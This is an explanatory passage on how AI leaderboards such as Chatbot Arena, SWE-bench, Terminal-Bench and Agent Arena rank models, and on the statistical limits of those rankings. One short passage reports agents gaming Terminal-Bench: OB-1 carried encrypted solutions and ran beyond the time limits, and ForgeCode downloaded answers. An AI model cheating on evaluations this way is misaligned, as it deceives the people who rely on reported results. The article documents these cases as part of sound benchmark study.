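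Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing. Under the April policy, new and leading models may appear more often. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the policy that also covers the site's agent mode, mentions only adjustments for the integrity of the leaderboard and for visitors' experience. In both versions, Arena states that it reweights the votes so that scores stay unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities. Reweighting can correct for some pairs of models meeting more often than others, but it can't correct for a developer's choice of which variant to release, or supply votes on new kinds of request for a model that has already been retired.

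Arena hasn't adopted the main recommendations of Singh and colleagues, who wanted it to strictly limit the number of private variants and permanently publish every variant's score. Yang and Chen propose a milder step. Leaderboard operators would ask the developer for the number of candidates and a record of how it fixed the list before seeing any results. They would then publish how many private variants a lead could withstand, under stated assumptions about how alike the variants are. Neither version of Arena's policy requires a developer to disclose how many variants it tested. A preliminary score from a company that tested one variant therefore looks the same as one from a company that tested 27, although luck may have added about 22 points to the second score and on average adds nothing to the first.

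## Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena: style, and ranks that rest on few votes

On April 5, 2025, Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a Chatbot Arena rating of 1417, enough for second place. The rating came from visitors' votes on a different version from the one released for download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) praises Maverick's ratio of performance to cost and, in the same sentence, attributes the rating to "an experimental chat version".

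LMArena then added the released version to the site. By April 12 it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which also notes that many models had nearly the same score. The gap of 30 places may therefore overstate the difference between the two versions, but it is far too large to be due to chance in a handful of votes.

Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before the release, so it had plenty of opportunity to learn what voters liked.

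### What Meta and LMArena said

On April 8, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and promised to update its rules.

*Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, reports that Meta told The Verge it experiments with all kinds of versions. The article notes that Chatbot Arena's rules didn't expressly forbid customised models, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. But Meta didn't tell readers that the result wasn't for the model they could download. LMSYS's rules for the site also limited the leaderboard to models that outsiders could use, and Meta didn't say in its announcement whether the experimental version was one of them.

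Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained its models on test questions. He blamed the reported uneven quality on services that were still adjusting their setups. Faulty setups could have lowered the released version's rating, but they probably wouldn't explain why the two versions wrote so differently.

Under the current rules, Arena removes a model from the leaderboard if the released version turns out to differ from the one it tested before release, and the model can return only after a new evaluation. This addresses the substitution, but a company can still tune the model it releases to please voters. The April 2026 version of the rules also let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. A developer could use one to make a model chattier without retraining it. The undated version of the rules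 no longer mentions this option.

### Longer and more cheerful answers

The published battles showed that the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoji. To measure the differences, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, gave the released version the same prompts and paired its answers with the published ones. An AI judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then picked the answer in each pair that showed more of a given trait. Their measure, called strength, works out as

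strength = share of pairs in which the experimental version showed more of the trait − share in which the released version did

| Trait | Strength |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic tone | 0.95 |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 |
| More formal language | −0.37 |
| Follows the requested output format more strictly | −0.14 |

A strength of 0.97 means the experimental version gave the wordier answer in at least 97% of pairs. The last row is more worrying for anyone who wants to use the model for work, because the version with the much higher rating was somewhat worse at keeping to the format the user asked for.

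### What a vote measures

Visitors to Chatbot Arena may check the facts or run the code before they vote, but the site doesn't require it.

Findeis and colleagues also compared voters' choices with the answers' traits in 10,000 arena conversations from mid-2024. Structured formatting had a strength of 0.17, verbosity 0.16, factual correctness 0.11 and admitting uncertainty −0.05. A trait's strength also depends on how often two answers differ in it, so these figures don't prove that voters care more about formatting than about truth. When both models get an easy fact right, for example, correctness can't decide the vote. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, tested the question more directly with deliberately flawed answers. Evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

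Using expert voters instead of non-experts would reduce the preference for long answers only a little. In another dataset that Findeis and colleagues analysed, the preference for verbose answers had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 among experts, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge.

The released Maverick looked better on standard tests than on the arena. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* lists it as 15th of 101 models on Epoch AI's combined capability index when it was released. It was also ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Artificial Analysis' index. But it did badly on Fiction.live's test of questions about long stories. The Decoder reports that with 120,000 tokens of text, it answered 28.1% correctly, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results cover only the released version, so they can't show whether tuning for voters made the experimental one better or worse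 at such tasks.

### How style control works

LMSYS had been trying to separate style from content since 2024. Its method, style control, adds the length and formatting of answers to the Bradley-Terry model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method.

For every battle, a program counts the tokens, lists, headers and bold passages in both answers. It divides the difference between the two counts by their sum, so that relative differences matter. A gap of 20 tokens comes to 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but to 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. The program then puts the four features on a common scale and adds them to the formula for the chance of winning:

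probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − s))

s = 0.249 × length + 0.031 × lists + 0.024 × headers + 0.019 × bold

As before, a and b are the models' strengths. The program estimates the strengths and the four coefficients together from the recorded votes. The site then ranks the models by strength alone, so the ranking reflects how often A would beat B if their answers had the same length and formatting.

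Length matters most. If the common scale is in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than an equally good one beats it about 56% of the time, an advantage of about 43 rating points, compared with about 3 for bold text. But the features overlap. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

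Style control changed some ranks considerably in August 2024. Hard prompts are a separate category on the site.

| Model | Overall rank | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

GPT-4o-mini had shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a result that puzzled many users. After the adjustment it was seven places lower.

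The experimental Maverick fell only from second to fifth under style control, and its rating dropped 110 points to 1307. Style control changes every model's rating, so that drop doesn't measure how much the model's own style had helped it. Fifth is still far above the other version's rank of 32nd, which suggests that length and formatting explain only part of the gap between the two.

Tone may explain some of the rest. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and five categories of tone to the regression, and the experimental Maverick was among the models that dropped. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, without adjusting for other differences between the answers. Emoji had a very small negative coefficient after accounting for tone, length and formatting, so voters probably liked the cheerful tone of Maverick's answers more than the emoji themselves.

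### When style is part of quality

Style control can also take away credit that a model deserves. A numbered list of installation steps is easier to follow than a paragraph, so a user can reasonably prefer it. LMSYS gives the example of a model that reasons step by step, whose answers are both longer and more likely to be right. The regression can't fully separate the effect of length from the effect of correctness, so it may attribute to length some of the votes that the model won by being correct.

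Which rating to use therefore depends on how the answers will be used. Someone choosing a chatbot to talk to may reasonably prefer the ordinary rating. The adjusted rating, though still imperfect, is more relevant if software will process the answers automatically, because bold text and enthusiasm are then of little use. LMSYS said it wanted to run randomised trials of length and formatting. For example, showing the same answer to some voters with formatting and to others without it would measure the effect of formatting alone.

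The method also assumes that style has the same effect in every kind of conversation. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in August 2025 LMArena noticed this assumption did not hold for models that search the web, and made the ordinary Bradley-Terry model the default for that leaderboard again.

Adding a term to the regression is easier to defend when it concerns something that can't be part of quality, such as which side of the screen an answer appears on. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its one-to-one chats into battles. It found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if their own company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now corrects for both in the same way as it does for style.

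### Two votes out of 57,477

Even if every voter judged well, a model's first place could still depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings exactly. The true minimum may be lower than the numbers this method finds, because it can miss smaller sets.

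| Data | Results removed to change first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

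Removing two votes was enough to swap the top two models on Chatbot Arena in this data, both previews of GPT-4. In those votes, the second-ranked model had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes was enough to change which models made the top five.

The Bradley-Terry model shows how close the leaders must have been. Removing one loss raises a model's strength by roughly

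change in strength ≈ p / (sum of p × (1 − p) over all its battles)

where p is the model's estimated chance of winning a battle. A surprising loss has a p close to 1, so removing it has about twice the effect of removing a loss in an even match. If the model has played 5,000 battles, most of them fairly even, the sum is about 1,250. Removing one surprising loss then adds about 0.14 rating points, and removing two adds 0.28.

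The standard error after 5,000 even battles is about 4.9 points. Two votes could therefore swap the leaders only if the gap between them was a small fraction of that error, in which case they were effectively tied. Overturning a 10-point lead the same way would take about 70 surprising losses. The researchers also chose the most damaging votes, and losing two at random would rarely matter.

The basketball result shows that this sensitivity can arise without careless voters. Nobody disputes who won a basketball game, yet 17 games out of nearly 110,000 decide which team comes first. MT-bench was much more stable, and Huang and colleagues think this is probably because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. But MT-bench also compares only six models, which may have differed more in quality.

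The site ranks models by confidence intervals, but this helps less than one might expect. Huang and colleagues found leaderboards on which a model held first place alone but had to share it after they removed a few votes. Any rule with a cut-off will have such borderline cases. Better questions can widen the gaps between models. In November 2025, LMArena introduced a leaderboard based only on expert-level prompts, about 5.5% of the total, and said that it separates models more sharply.

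People can also manipulate votes. Arena now removes votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns and discards duplicate votes in its image and video arenas.

### Votes and agents' work

There is little evidence from 2026 on whether arena ranks agree with results on agent tasks. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Landgrebe and Smith argue that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users rather than how well models handle long, consequential tasks. They do not compare arena ranks with results on such tasks. Their conclusion about persuasiveness goes further than their evidence, because they rely on the findings of Singh and colleagues, which mostly concern private testing and unequal access to data.

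The votes Arena counts now come from requests somewhat closer to agents' work. Since May 2026, Arena has included votes from battles inserted into one-to-one chats, where requests tend to be longer, harder and more often about coding. But voters still choose between two replies, and may do so before finding out whether the code works. In June, Arena launched a separate ranking of agents that also uses signs of success or failure during a session, such as whether the user downloads the files an agent has made.

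## SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench and tau2-bench: repeated attempts and tied ranks

Agent benchmarks use automatic checks instead of votes and give every agent the same tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source projects on GitHub. The agent changes the code, and the benchmark's tests determine whether the change solves the problem. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. In tau2-bench, agents serve simulated customers of businesses such as airlines, shops and telephone companies.

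On a fixed benchmark, every agent faces the same tasks, so none gets an easier mix. But agents can still do different amounts of work on each task, and some developers can submit more often than others. In 2025, for example, OpenBlock let its agent OB-1 spend 30 minutes on every task in an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, where most tasks had a 5-minute limit. According to Terminal-Bench (2025), this extended the limit on 75 tasks, and the organisers replaced the score with a footnote until OpenBlock resubmitted.

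### One success in four, or four in four

A benchmark that allows several attempts at a task needs a rule for counting them. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds half the time has a pass@4 of 94% and a pass^4 of 6%.

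In practice, evaluators estimate both scores from recorded attempts. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), who introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, the predecessor of tau2-bench, look at every possible group of k attempts. With n attempts and c successes,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of five attempts. Those five attempts form ten pairs, of which three contain two successes and one contains two failures, so pass^2 is 30% and pass@2 is 90%. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

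Over a whole benchmark, the two scores are usually much closer than 94% and 6%, because tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, both scores are 50% for any k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that an average success rate doesn't show how the chance of success varies across tasks. The first two rows below come from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), the third from *ORAgentBench* (2026) and the last from *cua-speedrun* (2026).

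| Model and tasks | k | Average single run | At least one success | All successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral 2, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 32 operations research tasks | 3 | 39.6% | 56.3% | 21.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 50 desktop computer tasks | 5 | 87.2% | 88.0% | 84–86% |

The last range follows from the other two figures in its row. If all tasks had been equally hard for DeepSWE-preview, it would have solved 88% of them at least once in five attempts and 0.5% in all five. GPT-6 Astra gained almost nothing from retries because its result on a given task was nearly always the same.

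Pass@k is a fair measure when something can pick out the good attempt. A programmer with reliable tests can let an agent write four patches and keep one that passes. Pass@k hides unreliability when a failed attempt does damage or nobody can recognise the good one. If an airline's agent cancels the wrong flight, a correct second attempt comes too late. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for such work. Pass^k also shows whether failures are predictable. A company whose agent always fails the same tasks can assign those to its staff, but can't if the agent fails different tasks each time.

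*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that both formulas also assume earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. A benchmark can meet this assumption by resetting its database between attempts, which an airline can't do.

SWE-bench's main board accepts agents that make several attempts internally and then choose one answer to submit, alongside agents that make a single attempt. An agent that makes four independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would score 50% if it chose at random and 94% if it always recognised a correct patch. Choosing well is a skill, but readers can't tell from the rank that the agent needed four attempts. For readers who want to compare models, SWE-bench has a separate board on which every model runs in the same minimal harness.

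Retries don't have to raise the cost per success. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* defines cost per success as the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. An agent that makes four attempts at every task, each with a 50% chance of success, uses about 4.3 attempts per solved task. If a checker lets the agent stop at its first success, it uses 2 attempts per solved task, the same as an agent that tries each task once.

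How a benchmark counts repeated attempts can affect scores more than the differences between agents do. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, compared four agents on tau2-bench and found that pass@4 was 17.7 to 20.4 percentage points higher than pass@1. The data didn't clearly show which agent was better in any of the six pairs. Comparing one agent's pass@4 with another's pass@1 would therefore produce a large gap that came mostly from the number of attempts.

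### Submitting to the same board again

Developers can also submit to a board repeatedly, keeping the changes that raise their score. Some of those changes will help only on that board's tasks. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes that machine-learning competitions publish a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best, so that competitors learn less about the test from small chance gains.

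Ordinary resubmission seems to have done little harm. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, cite a review of more than 100 competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting. They argue that boards with several criteria are more vulnerable, because an entry can set a record on one weighting without leading overall. In their attacks on four language-model benchmarks, the attacker falsely took first place in 95% of trials when the board showed results by task, and in 49% when it showed only new overall records. Each attack used 2,048 to 32,768 submissions, so the results show what is possible rather than what developers normally do.

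*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies five combinations of harness and model with more than one submission to SWE-bench Verified. The widest gap between best and worst submissions was for EPAM's agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks in three submissions. Such a large gain probably reflects a better harness. The median gap was 5.4 points, but the public record doesn't show how much of this came from improvement, luck or fitting the test.

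Readers can't easily count the versions behind an entry either. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) traced 147 entries on two SWE-bench boards to 67 approaches and noted that developers don't have to document their designs in detail. Some approaches appear on both boards, so the figures overstate how often developers resubmitted to the same board.

Xu and colleagues estimate that luck adds about 0.9 points to the leading SWE-bench Verified score of 79.2%. Picking the highest score favors lucky results, which inflates the top score even when each developer submits only once. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

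### Testing whether a lead holds

Huang's procedure for comparing two agents starts by stating the estimand, the exact quantity that a score is meant to estimate. This includes the mix of tasks and who or what decides whether an attempt succeeded. The evaluator then calculates each agent's success rate on that mix, much as reweighting does for pull requests. To get a 95% interval for the difference, the evaluator redraws the tasks at random many times and recalculates it. The pair receives the first label in this table that applies:

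| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Unsupported | An agent has no runs on some part of the chosen task mix |
| Verifier-sensitive | Experts and an automatic checker choose different winners |
| Underpowered | The interval includes zero, or the lead is smaller than 2 points |
| Target-sensitive | The chosen mix reverses the published order, or clearly changes the gap by more than 2 points |
| Stable | None of the above |

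Live-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.5 solved 79.2% of SWE-bench Verified, and TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code solved 78.8%. The tasks come unevenly from 12 code repositories. If each repository counts equally, the scores become 76.8% and 78.0%, and TRAE leads. But the comparison is underpowered to detect a 1.2-point difference, so neither agent can be ranked above the other.

Huang applied the procedure to all 45 pairs in the top ten, again with equal weight for each repository. Five pairs were stable, one was target-sensitive and 39 were underpowered. These labels use pointwise intervals, which have a 5% error rate for each pair, so about two pairs would seem to differ by chance even if all ten agents were equally good. With simultaneous intervals, which limit the chance of any error across all 45 pairs to 5%, no pair showed a clear difference. A buyer can use the pointwise interval to compare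 two agents chosen before seeing the results, but needs the simultaneous intervals to search the table for a winner.

In simulations with known answers, the procedure gave the right label in 96% to 100% of runs. The 2-point margin is a convention, and a company that handles millions of tasks may care about smaller differences. Weighting repositories equally makes differences harder to detect on SWE-bench, because it gives repositories with only a few tasks a large influence on the result.

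### Tiers on three boards

The leaders are hard to separate even on the ordinary scores, which count every task equally. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) compared agents task by task and divided each pair's average difference by its standard error. They then shuffled the agents' names within each task to see what ratios would arise if all the agents were equally good. They counted a pair as different only if its actual ratio exceeded the largest ratio in 95% of the shuffles. They then set aside the pairs that passed and repeated the test on the rest. The procedure has about a 5% chance of making even one false distinction.

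Dong and colleagues grouped agents into tiers by going down the ranking and starting a new tier whenever an agent was significantly worse than the current tier's leader. The top ten agents formed a single tier on each of SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop computer use, the seven leading agents with detailed results formed two tiers. No two adjacent agents differed significantly on any of the three leaderboards.

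The SWE-bench top ten were only 3.6 points apart and formed a single tier, compared with 19.2 points and three tiers in September 2024. The test usually detects differences of about 6.3 points, so it would miss many smaller ones. The single tier is also uncertain, since random resamples of the tasks gave two tiers 59% of the time.

Liu and colleagues found that the leaders mostly solve the same problems. In their July 2026 data, all of the top ten solved 285 of the 500 tasks and none solved another 51. Only the remaining 164 tasks could help rank them. For a pair of agents, only the tasks that exactly one of them solved matter. If agent A alone solved b tasks and agent B alone solved c, the difference is significant when roughly

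|b − c| > 1.96 × √(b + c)

Neighbouring entries in the top thirty typically had different results on 61 tasks, so one had to lead by about 15 tasks, or 3 percentage points, to pass the test. The median lead was one task, and none of the 29 neighbouring pairs passed.

Removing the tasks that all the leaders solve or fail would widen the gaps in percentage terms but wouldn't separate any more pairs, because those tasks already have no effect on the test. Separating a typical pair of leaders with more tasks of the same kind would take about 26,000 tasks in total. Tasks on which the agents differ more consistently would be far more useful. Liu and colleagues also show that the test works well when agents differ more. On the larger SWE-bench test set, where scores ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, it separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs.

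The size of the leading tier depends heavily on the rule. These are the results of different analyses of SWE-bench Verified in 2026, from slightly different versions of the board:

| Analysis | Rule for a new tier | Leading tier |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Worse than the tier's leader, without correction for many comparisons | 8 of the top 30 |
| Xu and colleagues | No rank shared by all the agents' 80% rank intervals | 13 of 173 |
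| Liu and colleagues | Worse than the tier's leader, with correction | 19 of the top 30 |
| Dong and colleagues | Worse than the tier's leader, with correction by shuffling | 23 of the top 30 |

Requiring stronger evidence of a difference between agents makes the leading tier larger, so a tier of 23 doesn't mean that 23 agents are equally good. Most submissions include only one run per task, so these analyses can't separate an agent's ability from the luck of that run.

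### When the checker is wrong

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *UTBoost* that SWE-bench's tests often accept patches that don't fix the problem. Dong and colleagues used results from stricter tests, which rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches. At that rate, an agent with a score of 78% would lose about 14 points.

Most of this error affects all agents alike, but the part that differs between agents is about 2 points, which is larger than the typical gap of 0.2 to 0.4 points between neighbours. Applying the stricter tests reduced the leading tier from 23 agents to five. It also reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that hadn't been exactly tied, but deleting the same share of passes at random also reversed 8 on average. Better tests can therefore change which agents belong in the leading tier, but the order of neighbours remains mostly noise. Dong and colleagues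 treat the stricter tests as correct, so they overestimate the original error if those tests reject any good patches.

Checks can also reject correct work. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of its 89 tasks in version 2.1. In one, the instructions specified a query in one database language while the tests required another. Other tasks gave agents too little time or computing power, or depended on websites and software that had since changed. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 gained 12.1% from the fixes, the most of any agent the organisers reported.

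Retries make a lenient checker more harmful. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of producing a correct patch and a 10% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. With one attempt, the user gets a wrong patch 10% of the time. If the agent has up to four attempts and stops when a patch passes, the user gets a correct patch 81% of the time and a wrong one 16% of the time, and the reported success rate would be 97%.

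Agents and their developers can also get around the checks. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* reports that OpenBlock stored encrypted solutions inside the agent OB-1, and that another agent, ForgeCode, downloaded solutions from the internet. The organisers removed OB-1 from the board and changed the affected ForgeCode results to failures. They now require a full record of every successful attempt and plan to have an AI agent review these records for loopholes.

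When a benchmark uses an AI judge, the choice of judge can change which agent ranks first. AgentRewardBench has expert verdicts on 1,302 attempts by four web agents. By Huang's count, the experts put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, with a success rate of 33.9% against GPT-4o's 32.8%, but a GPT-4o-mini judge put GPT-4o first. The judge accepted 18% of the attempts that the experts had marked as failures. With the top two agents only about a point apart, a small bias in the judge was enough to reverse their order.

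### Credit for doing better than a pass

Dong and colleagues argue that pass/fail scoring throws away useful information. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query but records only whether it met a threshold, so an agent whose query is ten times faster gets the same credit as one that barely passes.

Their remedy is to score the measured quantity. An attempt that fails the basic check gets zero. Otherwise,

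score = log(result / baseline) / log(reference / baseline)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. Suppose the original program is the baseline and a human expert made it 4 times faster. An agent that matches the expert gets 1 point, one that makes the program 2 times faster gets 0.5, and one that makes it 8 times faster gets 1.5. The logarithm and the maximum prevent a few enormous gains from dominating the average.

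Dong and colleagues rescored existing results this way. The table shows the number of tiers among the top ten models, or among all seven for SWE-fficiency.

| Benchmark | Attempts that beat the reference | Tiers, pass/fail | Tiers, graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | 48% | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster numerical programs) | 71% | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster real software) | 36% | 4 | 4 |
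| MLE-bench (machine-learning contests) | 11% | 4 | 3 |

Graded credit helped most on ALE-Bench, where five models reached the median human's level on 39 of the 40 problems. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's level would also have separated the newest models, but 89% of the earlier models would have scored zero on every problem. On MLE-bench, pass/fail scoring already separated the leaders, and the widely varying contest scores only added noise.

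Graded credit also requires a task with a suitable quantity to measure. Dong and colleagues found one in 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, but in none of the tasks they sampled from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and tau2-bench. They reran 13 of the 18 with four models, and three of them, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tied on passes. On one task, Claude's median program was 10.9 times faster than the original, compared with 1.3 times for the other two. But averaged over the 13 tasks, graded credit separated only one pair of the three tied models, and that difference disappeared when they compared only successful attempts.

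Partial credit from experts may be more useful for ordinary programming tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) uses detailed marking schemes to score how much of a requested change an agent completed, and separated seven models into four tiers. Four of those models scored within 0.9 points of one another on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, but their scores spanned 34.8 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE. The two benchmarks also use different tasks and harnesses, so partial credit may explain only some of the wider spread. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were statistically tied overall on ExpertCrowd-SWE, yet their scores differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks.

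### Reporting cost beside success

Agents with similar scores can use very different amounts of computing. Among the six tied agents in Terminal-Bench's top ten that recorded their token use, median tokens per run varied by a factor of 7.3. Dong and colleagues could calculate the cost of four of them, which ranged from $0.44 to $2.47 per run, and the cheapest agent to run used the model with the highest price per token.

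Using more tokens doesn't reliably raise an agent's score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. Agents that used more tokens tended to be more accurate on six of the nine benchmarks. But raising the same model's reasoning effort left accuracy unchanged or lowered it in 21 of 36 comparisons.

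Dong and colleagues want cost reported separately because any combined score depends on the weight given to cost. On ALE-Bench, raising that weight from 0.5 to 2 reversed the order of 129 of 137 neighbouring pairs. The two main cost-aware leaderboards for agents also report success and cost separately, but present them differently.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard plots accuracy against total cost for each benchmark and marks the Pareto frontier, which shows the highest accuracy at each budget. The most expensive model was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. On a web browsing test, one agent cost $1,577 and another $171, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the leaderboard's researchers, used similar charts with averages over five runs.

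The Open Agent Leaderboard instead gives each agent one row, with its average success rate and cost per task over six benchmarks, and ranks agents by success rate. The last column below shows cost divided by success rate.

| Agent and model | Success | Cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Solo, Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | $8.54 | $11.70 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | $8.03 | $11.99 |
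| Smolagents, Claude Opus 4.5 | 66% | $4.39 | $6.65 |
| ReAct + Shortlisting, Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | $0.66 | $1.06 |
| ReAct + Shortlisting, Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | $3.78 | $6.10 |

Over 100 tasks, the top agent would solve 11 more than the Gemini agent and cost $788 more, or about $72 for each extra success. It is worth the extra money only if a solved task is worth more than that to the buyer. Huang made the same kind of comparison on tau2-bench and found Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferable unless a success was worth less than about $19, in which case the cheaper o4-mini was preferable.

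A single row per agent is easier to use, but it averages over very different kinds of work. A buyer who needs only a coding agent will learn more from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's separate charts or the Open Agent Leaderboard's breakdown by benchmark. Both formats should include failed runs in the cost, since these cost 20% to 54% more than successful ones in the Open Agent Leaderboard's tests.

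Kapoor and colleagues also plot accuracy against tokens, because prices change quickly. For example, OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% after release. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when they plotted accuracy against tokens, but for only one when they used dollars.

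## Agent Arena and CoArena: assigning agents at random

A fixed benchmark gives every agent the same tasks, but those tasks may not resemble the work people bring to agents. Records of real use cover that work, but people choose their own agents, and those with hard jobs may choose differently from those with easy ones. Agent Arena, which Arena launched in June 2026 alongside its older vote-based rankings, uses real tasks but assigns the model at random. Visitors describe a task in the site's Agent Mode, and the ranking depends on how the sessions turn out.

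Random assignment gives every model about the same share of hard tasks and demanding users over many sessions, so nobody has to measure how hard each task was. Clinical trials assign treatments at random for the same reason.

Arena recorded 160,480 tasks across 128,244 sessions in one week. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5%, followed by research at 10.8% and planning at 10.6%. In one long session, a user had an agent rework the control system of a simulated underwater vehicle, which took 162 turns and 494 tool calls.

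### Weighting sessions by their chance of assignment

The site doesn't assign every model equally often, so a plain average over all sessions would mostly describe the models it assigns most. Arena instead compares each model with a baseline mix, usually one in which all the models have equal shares. For a single signal, such as whether the user approved the result, the estimate is

effect of model t = Σₜ wᵢYᵢ / Σₜ wᵢ − Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ

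wᵢ = q / pᵢ

Here Yᵢ is the outcome of session i, Σₜ sums over the sessions that used model t, and Σ sums over all sessions. The weight wᵢ is q/pᵢ, where q is the share of the session's model in the baseline mix and pᵢ is the chance that the site would assign that model to that session. If all models have equal shares, wᵢ is proportional to 1/pᵢ.

Suppose the site assigns model A to 90% of sessions and model B to 10%.

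| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 900 | 100 |
| Successes | 540 (60%) | 70 (70%) |
| Weight per session | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 |
| Weighted sessions | 500 | 500 |
| Weighted successes | 300 | 350 |

The baseline mix succeeds 650 times in 1,000, or 65%, so A's effect is −5 percentage points and B's is +5. Without weights, the average would be 61%, and A would look almost average at −1 point.

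Splitting the sessions evenly would give the same effects on average but narrow the 95% interval from 4.8 points either way to about 3. Both models share the wider interval here because each makes up half of the baseline. With dozens of models, assigning one rarely would mostly widen that model's own interval. Extra sessions, like extra votes on Chatbot Arena, make a score more precise without raising it, and a developer can't attract more sessions by cutting its price.

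The weights also correct a bias that appears when the site changes the odds of assigning each agent. Suppose agents A and B are equally good, and both succeed 80% of the time in the first month but only 40% in the second, when users bring harder tasks. The site assigns A to 90% of sessions in the first month and 50% in the second.

| | First month | Second month | Raw rate | Weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
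| A | 720 of 900 | 200 of 500 | 66% | 60% |
| B | 80 of 100 | 200 of 500 | 47% | 60% |

A model that joined in the second month has no sessions from the first, and no weighting of its sessions can make up for the missing ones. Arena reduces this problem by giving recent sessions more weight, but doesn't remove it.

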